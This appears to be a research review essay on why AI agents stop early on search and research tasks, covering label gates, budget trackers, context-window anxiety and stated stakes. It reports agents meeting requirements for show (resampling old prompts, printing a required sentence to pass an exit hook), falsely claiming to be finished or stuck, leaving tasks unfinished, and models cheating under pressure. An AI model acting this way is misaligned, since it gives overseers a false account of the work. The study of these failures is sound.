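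The gate made the agents use nearly all their labels, but they wasted many of them. Late in the run, they ordered very large batches of poems from prompts they had already tested, which brought them to the 95% mark without any new ideas. Some repetition is sensible because the scores are noisy. If scores for poems from one prompt had a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented figure), 200 labels would give the average with a standard error of about 0.11, and 2,000 labels would reduce that to about 0.03. The extra precision helps only in choosing between two prompts that are almost equally good, and can't reveal a stylistic feature that neither prompt uses.

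Greenblatt's exit hook had a similar weakness, since a model could satisfy it by printing a required sentence. The gate measured something that takes real resources, but agents still met the requirement without doing what it was meant to encourage.

Refusing to let agents stop worked better in an older experiment. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers from scratch, with up to 12 hours for each. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently finished early, claiming either that it was done or that it had hit a problem it couldn't solve. The team then removed the option to finish and prompted the agents to work in small steps. OpenAI's o1 improved its score from 13.2% to 24.4% and o3-mini from 2.6% to 8.5%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21.0% to 16.1%.

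*PaperBench* made the two changes together, so its results can't show how much of o1's gain came from the longer run. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better than Claude, and that Claude might have beaten o1 if they had removed its ability to end early without changing the prompts. Extra time alone had limited benefit for o1, whose score mostly levelled off after the first hour of a 36-hour run on a subset of the papers.

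### Wasted effort may come from a lack of ideas

One possible explanation for the behaviour at the gate is unwillingness, with the agent doing the minimum that would let it leave. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, found similar waste in a setting where they could test other explanations. Their agents had 60 noisy measurements to find a good protein variant in a simulated laboratory. With each measurement, an agent could test a new candidate or retest an old one.

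In the main version of the task, which was artificially generated, three of the five models used 75% to 94% of their measurements to retest candidates. On data from a real protein, GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash tested an average of only 3.9 different candidates per campaign, and DeepSeek V3.1 tested 2.4. A simple scripted strategy that mostly tried neighbours of its current best candidate did far better than either model.

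Karim and Keon gave the three models different kinds of help. The share of repeated tests changed by at most five percentage points when the models got a running summary of past readings, meant for a model that loses track of its results, or an explanation of how the landscape of candidates was built. A list of untried candidates cut the repeats in all three models. On GB1 it also closed most of the gap between the scripted strategy and the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. These models had been repeating tests largely because they couldn't think of enough new candidates worth trying.

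The gated poetry agents may have had the same difficulty. In its strategy advice, Fulcrum told them to look for different hypotheses but did not supply any. If giving them a list of untried stylistic features stopped the resampling, that would suggest they had lacked ideas. If they ignored the list and kept ordering large batches of old prompts, unwillingness would be a better explanation.

### The note also contained information

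The learnability note gave the agent information, so it tested more than willingness. Without the note, an agent that has tried many prompts and still scores 4 doesn't know whether 4 is close to the ceiling, which the note put near 9.

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) analyses this kind of uncertainty mathematically. When a problem's difficulty is unknown, repeated failures may mean that the approach is wrong, or that it is right but slow to succeed because the problem is hard. The best policy therefore sometimes involves returning to an abandoned approach, which would never be optimal if the difficulty were known.

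A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much an assurance could be worth. An agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a much better prompt exists. If one exists, each round of experiments has a 30% chance of finding it. After five failed rounds, the agent should believe that a better prompt exists with probability

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7^5}{0.5 \times 0.7^5 + 0.5} \approx 0.14$$

Its chance of success in the next round is then about 4%, and stopping may be reasonable. If someone it trusts says that a better prompt certainly exists, the chance returns to 30%. In this example, the next round becomes about seven times as promising even though the agent's ability and willingness to work haven't changed.

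In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Tristan Hume of Anthropic describes a case that fits this account. Hume gave Claude Opus 4.5 a hiring test that involves making a program run in as few clock cycles as possible. The model met the passing threshold in under an hour, then stopped because it had concluded that memory access speed made further progress impossible. Most human candidates reach the same conclusion. Hume then told the model what cycle count was achievable, and after thinking for a while it found the trick that got around the limit. After two hours, it had matched the best human score for that amount of time.

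This is a single run, and Hume doesn't report one in which he only said "continue". Another of his attempts suggests that a target isn't always necessary. Opus 4.5 made progress on a different optimisation problem but missed the most efficient solution until Hume turned on a setting with a larger thinking budget.

An agent's beliefs can also affect its persistence without changing what it knows about the task. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained small models to hold positive or negative beliefs about themselves, and those with a negative view of their own competence gave up on hard problems more often. Training could therefore cause early stopping by instilling a discouraging belief, but the experiment did this deliberately and doesn't show that ordinary training does it.

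More information doesn't always improve an agent's decision about when to stop. In the broken-search experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that explicit permission to answer without evidence made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, regardless of how it had assessed its search results.

Fulcrum could separate the effect of information from that of encouragement by testing three versions of the note. One would say the task is learnable but give no number, another would give the number without saying whether the agent should expect to reach it, and a third would state a lower ceiling, such as 6. If the agents' scores followed the stated ceiling, the agents would be using it as a target. If assurance alone worked just as well, the obstacle was more likely the agents' doubt about whether to continue.

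### What a fresh context restores

Handoff and compaction both worked by shortening the agent's context, which could explain the gains in at least two ways. A model may get worse at reasoning as its context fills up, so a shorter context would restore some of its ability. Or a long record of work may make the model more likely to treat the job as finished.

The group looked for the effect at a budget of 1,000 labels, where agents already used nearly all of them and early stopping could explain little. It told each agent that its budget was 200 labels and replaced the agent when it submitted, until five agents had used all 1,000. Scores rose considerably. Compaction also helped, and both methods used roughly 2.4 times as many of the agent's own tokens for about the same number of labels. At a budget of 100, replacing the agent every 10 labels worked better than replacing it every 20, and both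 beat a single agent.

When the group plotted progress against tokens instead of labels, the slopes were about the same as in ordinary prompted runs. Fresh context had made the agents more efficient per label mainly by keeping them thinking for longer. Whether that counts as a gain in efficiency or a change in propensity therefore depends on whether the experimenter measures labels or tokens.

That favours an effect on persistence but doesn't rule out one on ability. An ordinary run may end before its reasoning visibly deteriorates, and the fresh agents may have kept up the same slope because they avoided that decline. The staged handoff also changed the budget each agent believed it had, and an agent with only 200 labels has a reason to think harder about each one. Compaction is cleaner evidence because it shortened the context without dividing the stated budget. A further control could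 give a fresh agent a long context of irrelevant text. If its progress per token fell, length itself would be harming its ability.

### From pleasing a judge to researching a question

The experiment covers one kind of task with five hidden judges, and no independent replication appears to have been published. Its lead author, zef, is a founder at Fulcrum who works on agent infrastructure, according to zef's forum profile, so the group has an interest in showing that better harnesses matter. Fulcrum presents its results as evidence that such interventions can have large effects, and says it still wants to test them in real settings.

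*VeRO* (2026) gives a reason to expect results to vary across other tasks. In the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised other agents to improve their scores, with a budget of 2 to 32 rounds. A retail customer service agent's score rose steadily with more rounds, from 0.412 to 0.528. Scores on a set of mathematics problems stayed between 0.890 and 0.897 whatever the budget, so stopping early there would have made almost no difference.

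Researching a question also differs from the poetry task because nobody returns a score after each search. The poetry agent could see that its score was 4, and the note explained what that meant. A research assistant has to judge for itself whether its evidence is good enough. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 64 submissions by agents working on open scientific problems and looked for three weaknesses defined in advance: lenient checking of their own work, too little backtracking, and narrowing the task on their own initiative. An agent that checks its own work leniently could start over any number of times and approve the same weak answer each time.

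When research agents do have a score, pursuing it harder can lead to worse results. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, the fire formula with the higher overall score was the worse choice because of its results for boreal forest. The poetry experiment mostly avoids this problem because the same judge scores the practice and final poems, and that judge's preferences define success.

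These differences bear on the group's broader claim that current models can do far more than they show, especially on tasks that are hard to verify. According to a sceptical argument in the discussion of *we are likely in an ai overhang and this is bad*, which predates the experiment, models may underperform on messy tasks, but there is a rough limit to the gap. The argument is that training has already brought out much of what models can do on the kinds of tasks it rewards, so their performance on those tasks is a generous estimate of what better elicitation could achieve on messy ones. The poetry results don't settle this, because the agent received a score for every poem, which made its task much easier to check than most research.

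The learnability note has a drawback for research, where the person asking often doesn't know whether the evidence exists. In Fulcrum, each judge was known to have a rubric to discover. Telling a research agent that the evidence exists may make it search more deeply, but may also make it less likely to report that it found nothing. A useful test would give the same assurance on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, and count both the extra correct answers and the extra invented ones.

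## Allowing more searches and more room

Another test for a stopping habit is to raise the agent's search limit and see whether it uses the extra searches. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with web-search agents in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*.

Their agent alternates between reasoning and calling one of two tools. The search tool takes a query and returns a list of results, each with a title, a snippet and a URL. The browse tool fetches the full text of a page. Each tool has its own cap, and every query or page counts as one use, so a batch of five queries counts as five. The run ends when the agent answers or reaches either cap.

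The main test was BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about hard-to-find facts. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with searches and pages averaged per question. The tracker in the last two rows displays the remaining budget.

| Condition | Cap per tool | Searches | Pages opened | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 7.87 | 0.60 | 10.3% |
| No tracker | 30 | 13.77 | 1.33 | 10.5% |
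| No tracker | 100 | 14.24 | 1.36 | 12.6% |
| Tracker | 10 | 8.48 | 1.09 | 12.8% |
| Tracker | 100 | not reported | not reported | 14.6% |

Without the tracker, the agent used about 14 searches whether it could make 30 or 100. Only 9.2% of its runs reached the cap of 30, and none reached 100. Liu and colleagues call this a rigid strategy, but the agent had no information about its cap. In the notation of *DRNoise*, the cap $B$ was not part of the history $H_t$, so the agent's policy could not respond to it. The cap could only cut a run off, and the number of searches was the smaller of $B$ and the point $\tau$ where the agent would have stopped anyway. Raising the cap therefore affects only the runs that would have hit it:

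$$E[\min(\tau, 100)] - E[\min(\tau, 30)] = 14.24 - 13.77 = 0.47$$

That is about five extra searches for each of the 9.2% of runs that reached 30. If those runs also produced the whole 2.1-point rise in accuracy, nearly a quarter of them must have gone from wrong to right, which is almost twice the agent's usual success rate. Some of the rise is probably chance, since Liu and colleagues give the 12.6% as an average of three runs with a margin of 1.2 points either way.

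So the flat search count shows where this agent stops when it isn't told its budget. The experimenters had to show it the budget to learn whether it would use a larger one.

### What the tracker adds

The tracker is a few lines of text that the software inserts after every tool response, showing how many searches and page visits have been used and how many remain. With a cap of 100, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 14.6%. The group also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, and added a Chinese version of BrowseComp and a set of expert questions that require searching. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of model and question set. The gains are small, but increases in all nine would be unlikely if the tracker had no effect.

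With a cap of 10, the tracker made the agent search slightly more and open nearly twice as many pages, and accuracy rose by 2.5 points. The agent without a tracker reached the same accuracy with a cap of 100, but it made 14.24 searches, compared with 8.48 for the tracked agent. Liu and colleagues conclude that the tracked agent used its budget differently rather than using more. They point out that a larger share of its tool calls went to reading whole pages, although it opened fewer pages in total than the untracked agent with a cap of 100.

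The tracker also comes with advice, given in the first prompt, for each level of remaining budget. With at least 70% left, the agent should send three to five different queries in one batch and open up to two or three promising pages. Between 30% and 70%, it should make two or three more precise queries per round. Below 30%, it should make one focused query, and below 10% it should avoid the depleted tool unless a call is essential. An agent that follows this advice will search broadly at first and then narrow down, even if it makes no use of the exact count. The experiment didn't test the count and the advice separately, so it can't show which of them helped.

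A result from customer service tasks suggests that the advice, or some general effect of the extra text, matters more than permission to continue. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 6.59 tool calls per task and scored 59.0% whether the cap was 30 or 50. With a cap of 50 and the tracker, which told the agent that it had more than 40 calls left, it averaged only 6.82 calls but scored 63.2%.

Telling an agent its budget can also help it finish in time. When Zhang and colleagues told their small models the budget and that an unanswered question counted as wrong, Qwen2.5-7B's average success rose from 19% to 33%. These models tended to wait for the last permitted action, so the higher score may not reflect better checking.

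### Making the agent continue

Liu and colleagues also tried rejecting the agent's answers. Whenever Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed one, the software prompted it to explore other sources before concluding, since it still had tool budget left. This continued until the agent had responded five times in a row without calling a tool. Accuracy improved at first and then levelled off, but with the tracker added, it kept improving past that level.

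This result suggests that ignorance of the budget doesn't fully explain why the agent stopped. The message told the agent each time that it had calls left, though not how many. An agent that stopped only because it thought it had none left should have resumed. Instead, this one eventually kept replying that it needed no more calls, much as Fulcrum's poetry agents did in the "work harder" loop.

A fixed habit fits better, because Liu and colleagues found that the untracked agent stopped when it believed it had a good enough answer or was stuck, even though its context window still had room. An agent that accepts its first plausible answer has a low standard of proof and could benefit from more care, but one that is stuck may lack the skill to think of a better query.

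The group's fuller system, BATS, gives some idea of how much skill the model already had. BATS adds a written plan that the agent updates as it goes, and it checks each proposed answer against every condition in the question. After a failed check, the agent either continues with its approach or starts again with a summary of what went wrong. If the run ends at the first answer that passes the check, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 18.7% on BrowseComp. If BATS keeps launching new attempts until the budget runs out, the agent makes 87.3 searches per question and scores 24.6%, about twice its score without any of these additions.

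So the model could find many more of these answers than it did by default. More searching alone doesn't explain the gain, because BATS also beat a plain agent that used a matching budget on independent attempts and took a majority vote. That difference came from how the software organised the work, so the procedure accounts for part of the gain, as with the shopping harness in *CAVEAT*. Even with this help, the agent got three quarters of the questions wrong.

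Some of the remaining failures may come from the experimenters' settings. The software deleted all but the most recent tool output, so the agent had to rely on its notes for everything it had read earlier. The experimenters also limited Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1,024 tokens of thinking and turned thinking off for Flash, though thinking effort is a separate variable. Under those conditions, an agent might stop early because it has lost track of its evidence.

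### Newer models and tighter caps

All three of these models are old. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly scores 84.4% on BrowseComp, compared with 12.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro using the plain search loop. A stopping habit measured in the older models may not exist in newer models.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *K-BROWSECOMP*, built a similar test from Korean sources. GPT-5.5 scored much lower on it, with 45.67% on the 300 questions that people had written and checked. To see whether the standard cap of 10 searches was limiting models' scores, the group doubled it to 20 on a sample of 100 questions, keeping the agent's logic, prompt and grading the same. Gemma-4-31B-it went from 29 correct answers to 28, and K-EXAONE-236B-A23B went from 12 to 16.

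Neither change is distinguishable from chance. Even if K-EXAONE's four-question gain came from four answers turning right and none turning wrong, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.125. Any other combination with the same net gain would be weaker evidence. Changing the search engine had a bigger effect on Gemma, lowering its score by 12 points.

The search counts suggest which models might have benefited from a higher cap. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used an average of 9.80 of its 10 searches when its answer was wrong and 7.47 when it was right. For GPT-5.5, the averages were 9.21 and 7.09. Both models were running into the cap on the questions they failed, but neither was in the test that raised it. Hard questions take more searches and also produce more errors, so the pattern doesn't show that searching longer was useless. Lee and colleagues make the same point and warn that the counts don't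 prove 10 searches were enough.

A.X-4.0, a Korean model, behaved differently. It averaged 1.43 searches on the questions it got wrong and 2.38 on the ones it got right, which left more than four fifths of its budget unused. Doubling its cap would therefore have changed almost nothing. Its research was shallow, and its transcripts show it settling on plausible snippets before it had checked every condition in the question.

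Lee and colleagues think the more common problem is how agents use their searches. Once an agent commits to a candidate answer, it searches for support for that candidate. In one example, the agent had to find a song from the soundtrack of a particular television drama. It fixed on the wrong drama early, searched within that drama's soundtrack, and returned a song from it. More searches of the same kind would have produced more evidence for the wrong answer.

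Caps do hold agents back when they are low enough. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tested an agent that answers questions from a database of linked facts. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4-Flash. It was told its budget at the start and warned after using about 80% of it. On the larger of two question sets, a cap of 10 calls cut off 118 of 258 runs before the agent had answered, and accuracy was 63.6%. Raising the cap to 30 increased accuracy sharply and left only 11 runs cut off. Raising it further brought no measurable gain, and even with a cap of 50 the agent settled at about 13 turns per question. It had been told its budget and stopped with some left, but it may have finished, since most of these questions did not need more turns.

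The benefit of a higher cap also differs between models. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) counted how many new facts models found with each successive query. GPT-5 and a search agent called MindWatcher tended to answer before they had enough evidence. MiniMax-M2.1 found less with its early queries, but it reached 24 queries in more than 250 cases, and the number of new facts it found per query did not drop sharply later.

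Liu and colleagues later tried their tracker on a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, in a coding test of 500 software repairs. With a cap of 50 tool calls, the tracker raised the share of successful repairs from 36.8% to 55.4%, a far larger gain than on BrowseComp. The gain is unlikely to come from deeper work, because the average number of calls stayed at about 46. That average means many runs were close to the cap or at it, so the tracker probably helped the agent complete a repair before it ran out of calls. Without the tracker, the same model reached 53.2% with 60 calls and 63.0% with 70, which fits this explanation.

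Some researchers estimate the effect of a cap without rerunning the agent. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) looked at when completed runs first found the relevant evidence, and estimated that a cap of 20 searches would keep up to 86–92% of the agents' accuracy. *DeepStress* (2026) ran its agents with a cap of 100 tool calls and then recalculated the results for other caps. Correct answers increased with the cap, quickly for some systems and gradually for others, such as GPT-5-mini at high effort. Both methods assume the agent would have made the same searches under a smaller cap. An agent that knew it had only 20 searches might choose them differently or give up sooner.

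### When the limit exists only in the model's estimate

An agent can respond to a limit that it hasn't reached. In September 2025, Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes Sonnet 4.5 as the first model the company had seen that was aware of its own context window. When the model estimated that it was near the end of the window, it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, though it gave very precise figures.

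Cognition first tried to stop the model from wrapping up too soon with a prompt at the start of the conversation. That was not enough, and Cognition had to add reminders at both the beginning and the end. It then enabled a 1-million-token context window but let the agent use only 200,000 tokens. This worked well, and the model behaved normally, without the shortcuts.

This trick changes how much room the agent believes it has without changing how much it can use. The limit was 200,000 tokens either way, but at 180,000 tokens the agent now believed it had used 18% of its window instead of 90%. If the shortcuts had come from a real loss of ability as the text grew longer, they should have continued, because the text was just as long. Liu and colleagues did the opposite in their runs without a tracker. They raised a cap the agent couldn't see, which changed the real room but not the agent's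 belief.

The evidence is thin, though. Cognition published no measurements of the fix's effect, such as the share of tasks left unfinished before and after. It reports a 12% improvement on its own tests, but that is for the whole rebuild, which included many other changes. Cognition also sells Devin, so it has a reason to present the rebuild as a success. It doesn't say whether the reminders stayed in the prompt when it enabled the larger window. If they did, the two measures may have worked together.

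Cognition suspects that training taught Sonnet 4.5 to track how many tokens its tool calls would produce, because the model ran many calls in parallel early in its context window and became more cautious as the window filled. A model with that habit and a pessimistic estimate would stop early, which would be reasonable if the estimate were right.

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this behaviour, which they and Cognition both call context anxiety. They gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so 12 disks take 4,095. All the problems fitted within the models' token limits. A panel of language models then read each failed attempt and judged whether the model had given up, claiming that the task was too long, or had tried and got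 the answer wrong.

Giving up accounted for 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures, 66.3% of DeepSeek R1's and 41.6% of Kimi K2 Thinking's. It accounted for only 10.7% of the failures of Sonnet 4.5, the model Cognition had trouble with. Both findings can be true, because the puzzles were given in fresh conversations, while the coding sessions had been running for hours. But the puzzle result shows that Sonnet 4.5 had no general tendency to avoid long tasks.

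Models that expressed the worry overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues see the overestimate as a cause of giving up. But they collected the estimates after the model had finished writing, so a model could have given up for another reason and then produced an estimate to match. A model that can't solve a puzzle may also say the puzzle is too long.

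Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They fine-tuned a model on correct solutions that contained no such worry, which cut the behaviour by more than half. This also improved accuracy more than fine-tuning on all the correct solutions, with and without the worry. Both sets teach the model how to solve the puzzle, so the extra improvement probably comes from the model continuing more readily. Since training reduced the habit so easily, training could also have created it, but the experiment doesn't show that it did.

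### Later models

Greenblatt's observations of later Claude models partly fit Cognition's account. The larger context window of Opus 4.6 seems to have delayed the early stops he saw with Opus 4.5, but not ended them. Claude can also get more room by handing part of a task to a subagent with its own empty context window, as Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes. With Opus 4.6, this improved BrowseComp results by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. The gain could come from the extra space or from the subagent's fresh start.

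The most detailed test of recent models comes from NVIDIA. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four models a tool that frees up room by replacing old parts of their history with a summary. The main task was 90 questions about US federal finances, which the agent answered by searching a large collection of documents. They shrank the context window to between 8,000 and 512,000 tokens and warned the agent when it was close to the limit.

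At 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly acknowledged the warning and gave its answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly made a summary and carried on. The warning was true, unlike the false alarms in Devin, but Opus could have continued and seldom did. It seems to have lost correct answers by stopping, since at small window sizes it did better when the software summarised its history automatically.

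Opus used the summarising tool in only 4% of tasks when the prompt told all the models to consider summarising only after they had used 85% of their window. When the group removed that sentence, Opus summarised regularly, and with a 128,000-token window it typically started with only 16% in use. So Opus could use the tool, and the low rate, which on its own could have been mistaken for inability, was largely due to the prompt.

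Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also started discarding material much earlier without that line, Kimi at 29% of a 128,000-token window instead of about 84%. At that window size and above, both scored about 8 points lower than with automatic summaries, so they were discarding material they had room to keep. Devoto and colleagues note that Kimi K3's developers penalised overly long attempts during training, which may have taught the model to save tokens even when it has plenty. Zavidnyi and colleagues deliberately produced what would be the same kind of effect in their small models. However, with only 90 questions, small differences may be noise, and Devoto and colleagues don't know how any of the four models were trained.

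The harness can hide much of a model's ability. With the same 32,000-token window, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21% when the software controlled what to summarise and 56% when the model did. A tester who saw only the 21% might have attributed it to weak research skills.

### Stopping with time to spare

In the cases above, the agent either didn't know its limit or misjudged it. That explanation fits less well for one agent in *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 20 research tasks on language models, some of which involve training a model for many hours. The agent killed a training run that would have taken about 10 hours, even though it had about 21 hours left and, according to Wu and colleagues, knew this.

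Before doing so, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the training was very slow and that it had "limited time" and only three submissions. It decided to look for a simpler approach that would train faster. Waiting would not have used a submission, and there was enough time left to complete the run twice. Wu and colleagues call this impatience and say that it led to a worse result. The agent's stated reason resembles the budget excuses Claude gave Greenblatt.

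The agent may still have misjudged how long the job would take. Even knowing that 21 hours remained, it had to estimate the job's length, and Igbinedion and colleagues found that models are often wrong about what a task requires. Wu and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a type of failure and don't report how often it occurs. To find out whether the agent misjudged the job or tends to avoid waiting, they could have shown it the expected finishing time alongside the time remaining and let it choose again.

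## Raising the stated stakes

An agent with budget left may stop researching because it can't tell from the request how serious a mistake would be. An experimenter can test this by asking the same question with and without a statement that an error would have serious consequences, then comparing how much the agent checks and how accurate its answers are.

A prompt can state the stakes in very different ways. An emotional appeal, such as "this is very important to my career", expresses how the user feels. A promise or threat sets a consequence for the model itself, such as a $100 tip or a shutdown. A realistic consequence affects the user or someone else, such as patients who will read the answer in a leaflet. An explicit scoring rule assigns points, such as one for a right answer and minus eight for a wrong one.

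In principle, the stakes determine how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose an agent would be right with probability $p$ if it answered now and $q$ after one more check. If the check costs $c$ and a wrong answer costs $L$, the check is worth making when

$$(q - p)\,L > c$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.80, $q$ is 0.90 and $c$ is 1. If the penalty for an error is 5, checking reduces the expected penalty by 0.5, which is less than $c$, so the agent should stop. If the penalty is 100, checking reduces it by 10 on average, so the agent should continue. But an agent that is sure of its answer, or expects nothing more from its search tool, believes $p$ and $q$ are equal and has no reason to continue, however high the stakes.

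### Emotional phrases, tips and threats

The early experiments measured accuracy but not depth. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues introduced EmotionPrompt, which adds one of 11 emotional or encouraging phrases to a prompt. They tested it on 45 tasks with six models, including GPT-4, and reported relative improvements of 8% on the Instruction Induction tasks and 115% on the BIG-Bench tasks.

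The averages in the same paper show much smaller gains. When the prompts contained no worked examples, mean accuracy on Instruction Induction rose from 51.65% to 51.98%, and GPT-4's fell from 80.75% to 78.96%. With worked examples, the mean rose by about two points. On BIG-Bench, where 0 corresponds to guessing and 100 to a human expert, the average rose from 10.16 to 10.61. Relative gains on this scale can look enormous when a score starts near 0. Llama 2's rose from 0.06 to 1.56, which is 26 times as large.

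Choosing the best phrase separately for each task raises the Instruction Induction average to 55.24%, but this uses the test results to choose the phrases. If the phrases made no real difference and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented figure), the best of the 11 phrases would still beat their average by about 3.2 points. The actual gap was 3.3 points.

Researchers next tested tips, after a social media post claimed that they improved answers. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) varied the promised amount from $1 to $1,000 and included a version in which the user said there would be no tip. In 2025, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested both tips and threats in *Prompting Science Report 3*, using difficult multiple-choice questions from the GPQA and MMLU-Pro benchmarks. Neither generally had a significant effect on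 overall accuracy. Changes in wording could make a large difference on individual questions, but it was hard to predict whether they would help or harm.

More recent work on emotional wording supports the same conclusion. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put sentences expressing six different emotions before questions from six benchmarks. Accuracy usually changed little, and strengthening "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" changed it only modestly more. The effects varied more on questions about social situations, where the emotion could plausibly be relevant to the answer.

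Pressure may also encourage shortcuts. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports exploratory results for the three models that cheated on a task. A shutdown threat barely changed their cheating rate, but repeated failure and criticism raised it from 68% to 86%. The researchers designed most of these analyses after seeing their main results, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds up, an experimenter who raises the stakes by scolding the agent could get worse research for reasons unrelated to how much checking it can do.

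These results are weak evidence about research depth, because a model that answers an exam question from memory has no sources to open, and if the answer isn't in its memory, more effort won't produce it. Extra effort can help more in writing tasks, such as those in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*.

### Consequences for the user

No published study appears to count an agent's searches or checks while changing only the stakes. In the nearest realistic test, *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) asked five models to complete tasks using documents that contained a false claim about health, psychology or economics. In the low-stakes version, the result might go into a personal blog or notes, and in the high-stakes version, into something like an official leaflet.

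Luo and colleagues used only questions that every model had answered correctly at least 80% of the time without the document, so the models had the knowledge to spot the false claim. Under high stakes, only Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 became less willing to do the task as requested, and the models flagged the conflict about as often as under low stakes. The document's plausibility mattered much more than the stakes. The models flagged almost all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

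Raising the stakes mostly failed to make these models disclose a problem they had the knowledge to recognise. We don't know whether it would have made them look for more evidence, because the study didn't count searches. The two versions may also differ in more than their stakes, since writing an official leaflet is a somewhat different job from updating one's notes.

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring checks. Its agents had to establish certain facts before taking an action such as issuing a refund, and a program verified from the record whether they had. Adding a line about urgency or an explicit warning made no clear difference to how often the agents acted without the evidence, but this comparison covered only 42 or 43 cases. If both versions ran on the same 43 cases, the smallest change McNemar's test could detect at the usual 5% level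 would be six cases, all changing in the same direction, so it would have missed the effect of a warning that improved one case in ten.

### Turning a stake into a decision

A model may correctly identify that an error would have serious consequences and still fail to determine how to respond. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this step with seven open-weight models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. For each question, a model could answer or consult an expert. The prompt gave the expert's accuracy, the fixed penalty for asking and the additional penalty for waiting. A correct answer earned 1 point, whether it came from the model or the expert, and a wrong answer earned 0.

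If the model is right with probability $z$, the expert is right with probability $a$, and asking costs $k$ in total, the model should ask when

$$z < a - k$$

If the expert is right 80% of the time and the penalty for asking is 0.1, the model should ask only when it is less than 70% sure. The team estimated $z$ separately, from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers when no expert was available.

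At the highest waiting charge, 1.5 points, even a correct answer from the expert left the model with −0.5 or less, while answering alone could never score below 0. All seven models still asked the expert, at rates ranging from 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. Introducing a waiting charge of 0.1 should have reduced asking, but in four models it increased asking by 12.0 to 14.4 percentage points. When asking was free, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by at least 42 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 to a rise of 5.6.

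All the models asked the expert more often when they were less confident, so they weren't choosing at random. To find out where the decision went wrong, the team removed the exam questions and gave the models only numbers: their own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the penalty for asking. All seven could pick the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time, but they chose the higher-scoring action on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials. Always choosing the same action would have been correct on 50%. When the prompt supplied both expected scores, the models chose correctly on 83.4% to 99.7% of trials.

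When the scores are supplied, the model doesn't have to subtract the cost from the expert's accuracy. Most of the models could read the numbers and all of them could compare two, but they often failed to combine the numbers to make a choice. Misreading explains some of the errors, because at least one model often couldn't pick out its own stated accuracy. A research agent with this weakness could recognise that an error would be serious and still search no more than usual. It might be able and willing to search further, but never work out that the higher stakes made another search worthwhile.

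This result may not apply directly to current research agents. The seven models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the team switched off their reasoning and read each decision from the first token of the response, so the models had to do the subtraction without writing anything down. In a wider test of 46 models, including some commercial ones, 16 clearly asked on more than half the questions at the highest charge, but 18 did not clearly exceed 5%.

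The main experiment also varied the price of help, while a stakes experiment varies the price of a mistake. You and colleagues tried a version closer to the latter, in which a wrong answer given without consulting lost $x$ points. The model should then ask when

$$z < \frac{a + x}{1 + x}$$

With an 80% accurate expert, a penalty of 1 point raises the threshold for answering without asking from 0.80 to 0.90, so the model should ask more often. Moving the deduction to wrong answers changed the models' choices less than the rule implies, and Qwen3-32B and SmolLM3-3B asked less often.

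Older commercial models had a similar difficulty. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) let models answer an exam question or refuse. Under one rule, a wrong answer lost a point, while a correct answer or a refusal scored zero, so answering could never score higher than refusing. The models refused only 6–42% of the hardest set of questions. When the question was replaced with a simple gamble under the same rule, the models refused 93–99% of the time.

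There too, using a separate prompt for each step generally raised scores when errors carried large penalties. The group had the model answer, then estimate its confidence, then decide whether to give that answer. Listing the same steps in a single prompt gave no consistent improvement. Without calculating the expected score, a model could also be too cautious. In one case, a model was 95% confident under a rule of plus 1 for a right answer and minus 8 for a wrong one. Answering would have gained 0.55 points on average, but the model reasoned that the possible loss outweighed the gain.

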